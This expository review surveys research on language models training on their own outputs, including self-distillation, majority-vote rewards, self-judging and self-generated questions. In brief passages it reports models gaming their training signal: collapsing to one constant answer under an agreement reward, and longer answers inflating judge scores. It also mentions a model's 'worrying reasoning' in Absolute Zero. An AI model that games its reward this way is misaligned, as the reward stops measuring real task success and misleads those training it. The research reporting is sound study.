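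1. The model attempts a problem, and an answer key checks the result. After a wrong attempt, the prompt continues with "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a correct one, it asks for a rephrased solution. The model trains on about 6,000 successful revisions.
2. The revising model becomes the teacher copy. It gets the student's attempt and the verdict, and scores the tokens of that attempt.

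The first phase is similar to STaR, except that the training text includes the failed attempt. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on eight mathematics and programming tests from 49.8% to 57.6%. The second phase raised the average to 60.3% and roughly halved the length of the answers. With the same questions and number of generated responses, GRPO reached 53.1% and SDFT 51.2%. GRPO might have done better with more passes through the data.

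The second phase achieved little without the first. An untrained model gained only 1.1 points when it revised its attempts, so its revisions offered little to learn from.

### When the hint makes reasoning worse

In July 2026, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, reported that OPSD lowered the average mathematics scores of all five thinking models they tested. The losses ranged from 0.8 to 6.4 percentage points. To find the cause, they trained Qwen3-1.7B with different teachers:

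| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the problem only | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B with the problem and solution | 35.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the problem and solution (OPSD) | 30.8% |

In the second and third rows, the same larger teacher helped the student when given only the problem but hurt it when also given the solution. Training attempts were at most 4,096 tokens long in every case, so short attempts alone can't explain the damage.

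The trained models did about as well as before, or better, when they had to finish within 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse than before when they could write more than 30,000, because they stopped reasoning sooner. They also used fewer words that signal checking or doubt. In one attempt that reached the correct answer, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote "but" as it reconsidered. The larger Qwen3-8B teacher, which had been shown the answer, gave that word a score of −12.7. This is the "Wait" problem from the baker example. A hint with only the final answer did less harm than one with a full solution.

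These results don't really contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who switched thinking off for the training attempts. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its average didn't improve, but it stayed at about 59% instead of falling to 53% as it did with thinking on.

In March 2026, Kim, Luo and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* They argued that a model given the solution has no reason to express uncertainty, so a student trained to imitate it learns to sound sure without having the solution that justified the confidence.

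They tested this with a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Without a hint, its solutions to 100 fairly hard problems averaged 13,054 tokens and 182 uses of words such as "wait" or "maybe". With a full solution in the prompt, its solutions averaged 1,873 tokens and 9 uses of such words.

Kim and colleagues then tried something very close to STaR's rationalization, fine-tuning the model on 800 correct responses that it had written with the full solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. Fine-tuning on 800 correct responses written without a hint lowered the score only to 51.0%. Since all the responses in both sets were correct, checking answers against a key would not have removed any of them.

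SDPO with full solutions as hints caused a smaller drop, about 40% of the original AIME score. To test whether the loss of uncertainty was a cause, Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO but penalised it for using any of ten words that express doubt, even in correct solutions. The solutions became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing such words causes some of the drop in accuracy, but probably not all of it.

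Kim and colleagues suggest that SDPO worked so well in its original experiments because the problems varied little. The chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, and the programming set has 131 problems. Their own mathematics set has 14,000, and they tested on problems that differed from those in training. A confident, direct style works when the test resembles the training. When they trained Qwen3-8B on at most 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly learned those problems with much shorter answers. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems.

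The harm doesn't occur in every thinking model. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical questions with SDFT, which raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 23.5%. The result is consistent with both groups' findings because the demonstrations contained no long reasoning and the questions covered a single field.

### How much does the solution contribute?

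Even when OPSD helps, the gain may not come from the solution. In the best-performing setup, the teacher copy has thinking switched on and the student copy has it off, so the two differ even without a hint. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, separated the effect of the hint from the effect of this difference, using Qwen3-1.7B. On 384 test problems, the model gained 1.8 points when the teacher copy had no hint, 1.7 when it had the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 when it had a polished solution. The 1.3-point difference between the polished solution and no hint was not statistically significant after a correction for testing six kinds of hint.

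In October, Qiu and Agarwal found that training with the solution could even make results worse. When tested with thinking off after 100 training steps, the 4B and 8B models trained without a solution scored 15.2 and 8.6 points higher than those trained with one. Most of the improvement seems to come from making the model's thinking-mode ability available when thinking is off. With thinking on, the differences were small and mixed.

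The teacher copy uses the solution. Qiu and Agarwal gave the 4B model problems it had failed twelve times, and adding a solution to the prompt raised its success rate from 1.1% to 64.2%. But a model can reach the right answer from a hint without working out where the student went wrong. The models flagged at most 25.5% of partial solutions that contained an error, even with the correct solution in the prompt.

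Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Shorter hints.** Kaur and colleagues' comparison favors giving the teacher copy only the final answer, though this reduced the harm without removing it.
- **A fixed teacher.** In Kim and colleagues' experiments, updating the teacher copy during training made the damage worse, since a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. Hübotter and colleagues found slow updates slightly helpful in programming, so this may depend on the task.
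- **Using the hint only for emphasis.** *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) argues that a student can't match a teacher whose predictions depend on information the student never gets. Its method uses the teacher copy only to decide how strongly to adjust each token, and doesn't train the student to match it.
- **Purified targets.** A variant called Purified OPSD reduces the signal that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the model would predict from the problem.

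The last of these has the clearest support. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with thinking on for both copies, so without a solution the teacher would be identical to the student, and the student would learn nothing from it. After 100 steps, ordinary OPSD had lowered the Qwen3 models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified version had raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. So a model can learn something from seeing a solution, but the gain is small.

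### Where the privileged information came from

| Method | What the teacher copy gets | Source of that information |
|---|---|---|
| OPSD | A worked solution | Mostly a stronger model |
| SDFT | A demonstration | An expert, or a stronger model |
| SDPO | Program output or a successful attempt | Tests or an answer key, and the model itself |
| Self-Distillation Zero | The model's attempt and whether it was right | An answer key, and the model itself |

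OPSD has no external teacher during training, but its data came from one. The solutions are from OpenThoughts, and Zhao and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning on them as distillation from a more powerful model. OPSD uses the same solutions differently. Similarly, He and colleagues note that the demonstrations in OPSD and SDFT typically come from an external teacher.

SDPO can avoid this because a computer produces the error messages and the model writes the sample solutions, though people still have to supply the tests or answers. The feedback can also come from a stronger model. *MulFeRL* (2026) ran SDPO with written feedback from GPT-4o as a comparison, so the "self-teacher" was passing on another model's criticism.

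Results from He et al. suggest that training on a stronger model's solutions does not always help much. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 50.0% after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, barely above its starting score, but 60.3% with Self-Distillation Zero, which used only right-or-wrong feedback. That feedback still required a known answer to every question.

Some methods also do without the answer key. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) mentions one that samples several solutions and uses the majority answer to choose a reference solution. When the model's most common answer is wrong, the teacher copy gets a wrong solution as its hint.

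## Can a model write its own questions and judge its own answers?

Most of the methods so far relied on known answers, tests or a separate judge. Researchers first removed the answer key, then the outside judge, then the questions, and finally the selection of outputs. Models still improved in every case, but without an outside check the improvement usually came from a single round, levelled off or reversed.

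### Voting instead of an answer key

Majority voting treats the most common answer among several samples as the correct one. The four solutions to the baker problem ended in 12, 9, 14 and 12, so majority voting selects 12 and keeps the same two solutions as checking against the answer key.

But suppose the model often leaves out the last three rolls, and eight samples give 9 four times, 12 three times and 14 once. Then 9 wins the vote, so the model trains on four wrong solutions and discards the three that reached the right answer, 12.

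Voting therefore strengthens whichever answer the model already favors. Suppose only two answers ever come up, and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A majority of five samples is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k}\approx 0.68.$$

If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the same vote is right just 32% of the time.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained Google's PaLM-540B on its own rationales. They sampled 32 rationales for each training question and kept every one that led to the most common answer. One round of training raised GSM8K accuracy from 56.5% to 73.5% with a single answer per question, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with voting at test time. The trained model was therefore almost as accurate with a single answer as the original was with voting.

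Wrong votes did limited damage on these questions. The more samples agreed on an answer, the more often it was right, and a wrong answer that won the vote usually came from fewer samples, so it added fewer solutions to the training set. The rationales also mattered, since training on the voted answers without any reasoning brought the model to only 61.6%.

Huang and colleagues also had the model write its own questions after seeing ten real ones, and kept the questions for which its answers strongly agreed. Training on these raised single-answer accuracy to 66.2%, an increase a little over half as large as the one from training on real questions.

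### Voting at every training step

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined voting with reinforcement learning in a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The method samples 64 answers to a question, gives a reward of 1 to those that match the majority and 0 to the rest, and trains on 32 of them with GRPO. It takes a new vote at each step, so the labels can improve as the model does. This let the trained model beat the original model's majority vote, which limits methods that vote only once.

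Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test questions themselves, without the answers. Its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on a 500-problem sample of MATH, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA Diamond. These results are not comparable with ordinary test scores, because the model trained on the 30 AIME questions for 80 passes. It also improved on mathematics benchmarks it had not trained on, so it learned more than a set of answers.

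A model that gets 12.9% on AIME must often vote for a wrong answer, so it is surprising that this works. It may work partly because a wrong vote can still give mostly correct rewards. If eight samples contain the wrong answer 9 twice and six other wrong answers once each, the vote wrongly rewards two solutions but correctly gives the other six nothing. A wrong vote does more damage when the model keeps making the same mistake.

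*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such damage in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On some competition problems, the model's initial vote found correct solutions that were lost during training. The paper attributes this to repeated rewards for wrong majority answers.

### When agreement replaces correctness

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained for much longer with the same kind of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of questions and averaged its scores on three competition tests that were not in the training data. On all three training sets, the model's best score was about twice its score before training. With questions from MATH or older AIME contests, it matched a model trained on the real answers.

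The third set, DAPO, has about 17,400 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training on real answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. After that, the model wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Training on MATH for more than two passes led to a similar collapse.

This happened because the reward measures only agreement, and a model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself. The reward rose sharply when accuracy fell, so the training was succeeding at the wrong objective. A single training step on the baker's problem can push the model in this direction. If four samples end in 12, 9, 9 and 14, the vote picks 9, and GRPO weights the samples −1, 1, 1 and −1. Training then discourages the correct answer as strongly as the multiplication slip.

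The same method did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues ran it on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer to each question. Once all samples agree, the weights become zero, so the model stops learning before it finds a shortcut that works for every question.

They tried three remedies on DAPO:

- **Stopping early.** Performance peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so a small set of questions with known answers was enough to find the stopping point. They used 1% of DAPO.
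- **Fixing the votes in advance.** Labels from the original model's votes kept training stable and worked about as well as new votes at every step.
- **Using easier questions.** Training on the third of the questions with the strongest agreement delayed the collapse beyond three passes through the data. The model reached about the same level as one trained on all of DAPO with real answers.

The second result weakens the case for taking a new vote at each step, at least for this model. The third needs no known answers, but it leaves out the hard questions that the model might learn most from.

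### The model as its own judge

Voting works only when a computer can tell whether two answers are the same, so it can't choose the best of several emails. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the model score its responses instead. They began with Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model had written these judgements itself, and the researchers kept the ones that agreed with human rankings. Each later round had four steps:

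1. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which stayed fixed, wrote new instructions by a procedure based on Self-Instruct.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each instruction.
3. The same model scored each response three times on a scale of 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preferred and a rejected example for DPO.

The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, was 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning and rose to 15.4% and 20.4% after the next two rounds. When it judged pairs of responses, its agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7% to 81.7%. A model trained without the human-ranked judging examples agreed 65.1% of the time, so those examples added 13.6 points and self-training added only 3.

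Some of the higher win rate may reflect longer answers, because their average length more than doubled over the two rounds and judges tend to rate longer text more highly. The researchers also preferred the later versions in their own blind comparison of responses to 50 instructions. But accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows.

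The wording of the scoring instructions also matters a great deal. The 65.1% came from a prompt under which the model awards one point for each of five qualities. With a prompt that describes five levels of quality for the model to choose from, the same model agreed with the human rankings only 26.6% of the time.

### Checking solutions without the answers

Judging a mathematical solution is harder than judging an email, because a fluent solution can still be wrong. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested whether a trained reasoning model could do it well enough to improve itself. They gave Qwen3 models questions from OpenThoughts in mathematics, science and programming, and threw away the answers. The model writes eight solutions to each question and then puts every solution through three checks:

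1. **Consistency.** The model works out from the solution what the question must have been, then compares this with the real question.
2. **Facts and logic.** It looks for false statements and faulty steps.
3. **Correctness.** It decides whether the solution answers the question correctly.

The model repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training set only if it passes all fifteen. The first check could catch the false positive in the baker's problem, because "15 − 3 = 12" leaves out the trays and a question reconstructed from it would probably leave them out too.

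One round of training raised Qwen3-4B from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. Its two science scores rose by an average of 5.6 points and its two programming scores by 4.2. The abstract gives larger gains, such as 16.7 points for mathematics, because it adds the gains on two tests instead of averaging them. The 8B model gained less in mathematics and science, and the 0.6B model gained less on average in every subject.

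The checks affected how much the models improved. When the check only asked whether each solution was correct, also repeated five times, the average gain in mathematics was 4.9 points instead of 8.4. Training on unfiltered programs made the 4B model worse at programming. But more checking was not always better, because a strict filter on too few solutions left little to train on.

The model can also run the checks at test time without any training, by writing up to eight solutions and returning one that passes. This takes up to 168 model calls per problem. With this method, the 4B model scored 68.0% on AIME 2026, slightly below the 69.3% that the trained model scored with a single answer. Much of the benefit of training therefore seems to be that the model can reach in one attempt an accuracy that would otherwise require careful checking.

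### Questions from a single prompt

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Self-Improvement Paradox*, also did without existing questions. Their method, Crescent, prompts a chat model tens of thousands of times with "Generate a diverse math word problem requiring multi-step reasoning". A small separate model turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If two questions are too close in meaning, the chat model changes one. The chat model then answers each question five times, and the most common answer becomes the label.

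Training Llama3-8B-Instruct on 75,000 of these examples raised its GSM8K score from 34.5% to 63.3% when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, the score rose only from 75.8% to 77.6%. Before training, the model could evidently solve most of the problems if it saw a few examples, so Crescent mainly taught it to solve them without examples.

Sun and colleagues interpret the larger gain more favorably. They had GPT-4o classify the 453 questions that the model got right only after training, and it attributed 63 of the earlier failures to the answer format and most of the others to faulty reasoning. But a model that has the ability to reason well can still reason badly if the prompt doesn't lead it to work carefully. The small gain with five examples is better evidence of how much new ability the model acquired.

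The vote and the removal of similar questions were both necessary. With five examples in the prompt, the model scored 73.0% when trained without the vote and 71.1% when trained without removing similar questions, both lower than its score before training. Adding more data stopped helping at about 75,000 examples. A larger pool from the same prompt and model seems to have offered little that was new.

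When a model writes programs that generate questions, using a stronger model may not help much. In *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on cause-and-effect problems generated by simulators that a language model had written. It improved about as much with simulators it had written itself as with those from GPT-5. The test covered only one kind of problem and 180 simulators from each model, but the result fits the earlier finding that small models can rewrite instructions as usefully as large ones.

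### Rewarding questions of the right difficulty

Crescent's prompt never changes, so the questions don't get harder as the model improves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind OPSD) trains the question writer as well as the solver. One model writes short programming tasks as the proposer and attempts them as the solver. Each task has a program, an input and an output, and the solver has to work out whichever one is missing.

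For example, the proposer might write a program that multiplies two numbers, subtracts 15 and adds 3, and choose the input (4, 6). Python runs the program and gets 12. The solver may then have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that produces 12, or write a program that fits given inputs and outputs. Python checks the result each time, so the label can't be wrong, as it could be with a majority vote.

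The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. If $\bar r$ is the share of its attempts that are correct, the reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1,\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This appears to favor tasks that are almost impossible, since one success in eight attempts earns 0.875 and four earn only 0.5. But the proposer can't choose the exact number of successes. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$ and it makes $n$ independent attempts, the expected reward is

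$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n.$$

The second term covers the cases where every attempt fails and the proposer gets no reward. With eight attempts, a task that the solver solves 1% of the time earns about 0.07 on average, and one that it solves half the time earns 0.50. The maximum is 0.65, at a success rate of about 26%. The reward therefore favors fairly hard but solvable tasks, although the success rate that maximizes it falls as the number of attempts grows.

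R-Zero, another system from 2025, trains two copies of a model, one to write mathematics questions and the other to answer them. It has no program to check the answers, so it treats the solver's majority answer as correct. If a share $\hat p$ of the solver's answers match the majority, the question writer's main reward is $1-2|\hat p-\tfrac12|$, which is highest when half of them match. Correctness varies most when the solver is right half the time, so these questions should be the most useful for reinforcement learning. But the solver's answers can also disagree because the question is ambiguous or the solver doesn't understand it, and then the majority answer is a poor label.

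*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a proposer for writing questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a solver for giving consistent answers or passing an external check. The paper reports gains in arithmetic, algebra and programming, but warns that models can reinforce their own errors without an external check.

Absolute Zero's results are strong for a method given no training questions. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points on a combined average of programming and mathematics tests. The 7B programming model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it practised only on programs. Earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues also report that a Llama model trained with Absolute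 Zero occasionally wrote worrying reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment".

Several rounds of plain filtering and fine-tuning can also work when a program checks the output by running it. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) trains a model to write video games and keeps only those that launch properly in a game engine. Each round added to the previous round's gains. The result depended on a strict check, which worked better with eight attempts per task than a looser check did with 32. The paper also shows why a model judge is risky here. When real artwork replaced plain colored shapes, one judge's score for the art rose to 1.8 times its previous level, although the game's code hadn't changed.

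### Training on outputs that nobody has checked

Finally, a model can be trained on its own answers without selecting the correct ones. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) at Apple had each model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty responses and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned each model on its remaining solutions without running the programs or checking whether they were correct.

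Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. On the hardest problems, the 30B model's pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so it had not simply become more likely to repeat its most common solution.

Zhang and colleagues sampled with altered temperatures and usually with truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before the model picks one. The model therefore trained towards a changed version of its own distribution, so the earlier calculation that a model learns nothing on average from its own unfiltered samples doesn't apply.

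They explain the benefit by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as a variable name that the code has already fixed. At a "fork", several tokens are reasonable because they begin different approaches, such as a loop or a recursive function. Lowering the temperature makes errors at locks less likely but reduces variety at forks, and raising it does the opposite. Developers normally have to use one temperature for the whole program.

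Even small error rates at locks add up. If a program has 100 locks and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets them all right only 13% of the time. At 99.5% per lock, this rises to 61%.

Suppose truncation keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out temperature at first.

| Position | Before truncation | After truncation |
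|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.98 for the right token, 0.02 spread over many others | 1.00 for the right token |
| Fork | 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20 for three good tokens, 0.05 spread over many others | 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21 for the three good tokens |

The same rule removes every alternative at the lock but keeps all three good tokens at the fork. Sampling those three at a temperature of 2 would bring their probabilities even closer together, to about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. A model trained on such samples can then use a higher temperature at test time without making as many mistakes at the locks.

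Zhang and colleagues show that the training loss at each position separates into these effects:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log K_\theta+(1-T)\,H_{1/T}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid S)\big)+T\cdot\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p_{\theta,T}(\cdot\mid S)\big)+\text{constant}.$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens that survive truncation, $K_\theta$ is the total probability the model gives them, and $T$ is the sampling temperature. Lowering the first term moves probability away from the removed tokens. The entropy $H_{1/T}$ measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over $S$. When $T$ is above 1, the factor $1-T$ is negative, so the second term favors a more even spread. The third term keeps the model close to the distribution $q$ that produced the samples.

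Two experiments support this account. First, changing only the temperature of the original 30B model gave scores between 41.3% and 43.5%, far below 55.3%. The second experiment used training data sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation, most of which was near-gibberish. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, so the model can't have learned much from correct programs, but training on this data still raised the score to 48.1%. The gain depended on truncation at test time, which removed the unlikely tokens that training had left in place.

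It is clearer that the model improved than by how much. The researchers compared temperature settings on LiveCodeBench v6, so the best results may partly reflect tuning to that test. On an earlier set of LiveCodeBench problems, the 30B model gained 8.5 points, compared with 12.9 on v6. The thinking version of the same model scored 66.1% before this training and gained only 2.1 points.

Lee and Liang found that training on unfiltered programs made Qwen3-4B worse, and Thinking Machines Lab had a similar result when it trained a Qwen model on the model's own answers. Neither result refutes Apple's, because unfiltered training can correct a model's token probabilities only under suitable sampling settings. Lee and Liang, for example, used a temperature of 0.8, which by the formula above makes the surviving tokens less even.

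### What these methods still needed

| Method | Main starting model | How long the improvement lasted | Remaining outside input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of voting | PaLM-540B | One round tested | Training questions and human-written rationales for the prompt |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10 to 80 passes, depending on the test | The test questions |
| Prolonged training on votes | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, then collapse | Training questions, and some answers to decide when to stop |
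| Self-Rewarding Language Models | Llama 2 70B | Still improving after the last round | Human responses and rankings, instructions from Llama 2-Chat, and Claude 2 to decide when to stop |
| Self-Verified Distillation | Qwen3-4B | One round tested | Questions, and tests with known answers to choose the final model |
| Crescent | Llama3-8B-Instruct | One round, with no benefit beyond about 75,000 examples | A small model to compare questions |
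| Absolute Zero | Qwen programming models | Continuous reinforcement learning | Python and three human-designed types of task |
| Simple Self-Distillation | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | One round tested | About 10,000 programming problems, and a test with known results to compare settings |

Several of these methods also started with models that had already had extensive post-training. Sun and colleagues designed Crescent for chat models and did not test it on a model that only continues text. Llama3-8B-Instruct could write a sensible word problem on request because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions.

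## Why does training on a model's own outputs stop helping?

A model that trains on its own outputs can learn only from solutions it finds, and a verifier can remove only the mistakes it detects. Both limits become more restrictive as training continues, so most of the improvement usually comes in the first few rounds.

### What repeated sampling can find

Suppose a model gets 32 tries at each problem. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution is $1-0.9^{32}$, or about 97%. If it solves a problem 0.1% of the time, the chance is only 3%, and the model would need nearly 3,400 tries to have the same chance as on the easier problem.

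The easier problem soon stops being useful too, because once the model solves it almost every time, it learns very little from another correct solution. A loop with a fixed set of questions therefore runs out of problems that are hard enough to learn from but easy enough to solve, which may partly explain why ReST^EM's later rounds helped less.

The set of solvable problems can grow, though. Suppose a problem needs three steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently, so it solves the problem 0.1% of the time. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 50%, the success rate becomes 12.5%, and at least one of 32 tries will succeed about 99% of the time. But if the model can never do one of the steps, practising the other two won't help.

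### The generation-verification gap

Finding a correct solution is only useful if something can pick it out. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how well a verifier does this with the generation-verification gap:

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f[w_g])-J(f).$$

Here $J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$, and $f[w_g]$ is the distribution of $f$'s outputs after verifier $g$ has filtered or reweighted them. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

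If half of a model's 1,000 answers are right, and a verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the filtered set contains 400 right answers and 200 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, a gap of 17 points. If the model learned to reproduce the filtered set exactly, and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, a second round would raise accuracy to 80% and a third to 89%. Each round would double the ratio of right to wrong answers, because the verifier accepts right answers twice as often as wrong ones.

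In practice the error rates change after the first round, because the verifier is more likely to accept a wrong answer that it has already accepted once. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it accepts all 600 remaining answers again, and accuracy stays at 67%. Large models come close to this. When Song and colleagues had models check the same answer 64 times, the larger ones gave nearly the same verdict each time for most answers.

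### How the gap varies

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from models without post-training and had each model judge its own answers. The table shows their results for Alibaba's Qwen-2 models on grade-school mathematics, trivia questions and 4×4 sudoku puzzles. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Model size | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
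|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.6 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.8 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4% | 2.0 | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7% | 2.1 | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The GSM8K gap doesn't grow steadily with size, partly because a model that is already 82% accurate has less room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest possible gain. For these four models it rises from 1.6% to 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3%. With suitable verification prompts, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. There were exceptions, such as the 7B Qwen-1.5 model, which did worse than the 4B one with one of the prompts.

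On trivia, checking an answer requires much the same knowledge as producing it, so the gap is close to zero at every model size. Checking a finished sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, yet only the largest models gained much from checking. Song and colleagues suspect that, during pretraining, smaller models had seen mathematical solutions being checked but not sudoku grids.

When a different model checks the answers, a stronger verifier produces a larger gap, and a stronger generator produces a smaller one because its mistakes are harder to spot. Combining several checks also widens the gap. For the 7B model, three ways of asking for a verdict gave gaps of 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points separately, and 5.5 points when an answer had to pass all three.

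The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own filtered answers to GSM8K, and it fell at about the same speed for every size. Some of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format. Pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the models became more reliable but solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

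To find out why, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 7B model and two other verifiers. Pass@k did not fall when they used an answer key, but it fell roughly as before when the much stronger 72B model was the judge, because the 7B model converged on wrong answers that the judge accepted.

### Sharpening what the model already knows

Without outside feedback, a model can't gain information that it doesn't already contain, but it can still improve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that trained PaLM on its own majority votes, explain how in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They call the process sharpening, which means moving probability towards the responses that the model itself rates most highly. In the simplest version, the rating is the probability that the model gives to the whole response.

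A model's most probable response can be hard to find. Suppose a model begins its solution to the baker's problem with "15" 60% of the time and with "4" 40% of the time. After "15" it continues in many ways, each with a probability of at most 20%, so no complete solution starting with "15" has a probability above 12%. After "4" it writes one sound solution 90% of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most probable next token leads to "15" and misses the better solution. Drawing several samples and keeping the most probable one will usually find it, and fine-tuning on the result lets the model produce it directly.

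The cost depends on how rare the most probable response is. Huang and colleagues define the coverage coefficient as

$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives to its most probable response to prompt $x$. If this probability is 10% for half the prompts and 0.1% for the other half, $C$ is $(10+1000)/2=505$, and nearly all of that comes from the harder half. They prove that in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to $C$. Filtering and fine-tuning comes close to this minimum. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can do better in theory, but they did not test this on language models.

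In the experiments, choosing the most probable of 50 responses beat ordinary sampling for every model and task. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on responses chosen this way raised its accuracy on MATH by 19% compared with always taking the most probable next token, but by less than 2% on GSM8K. The method sometimes favored short responses that left out necessary reasoning.

The models also produced a correct answer at least once in 50 tries for most questions, so a better verifier could have found many more correct answers than the models did by rating their own. That result overstates the models' underlying ability, though, because several tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, where 50 guesses would nearly always include the right answer. Sharpening also can't correct a model whose most likely answer is wrong, which is how training on majority votes can end in collapse.

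### Predicting where the improvement stops

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn the idea of a shrinking gap into equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary responses and $U_v$ its uncertainty about the ones it selects as best. Lower is better for both, and training changes them at the rates

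$$\frac{dU_s}{dt}=-\alpha E,\qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt}=-\beta E,\qquad E\approx k(U_s-U_v)-b.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how fast the solver and the verifier improve, with $\alpha$ the larger, while $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap drives training. Since the solver improves faster, the gap shrinks, and both curves approach their limits exponentially. If $G_0$ is the gap at the start, the solver ends at

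$$U_{s,\infty}=U_{s,0}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0-\frac{b}{k}\right).$$

As an invented example, let $\alpha$ be twice $\beta$ and let $b$ be zero. A solver that starts at 1.0 with a verifier at 0.8 ends at 0.6. If the verifier starts at 0.7, the solver ends at 0.4, so an early advantage of 0.1 in verification lowers the solver's final value by 0.2.

The equations fit ten epochs of training on Phi-4-mini well, but this is limited evidence for them because many processes that level off look exponential. Sun and colleagues chose the equations by analogy with physics rather than deriving them from how networks learn. A model can also have low uncertainty and still be wrong.

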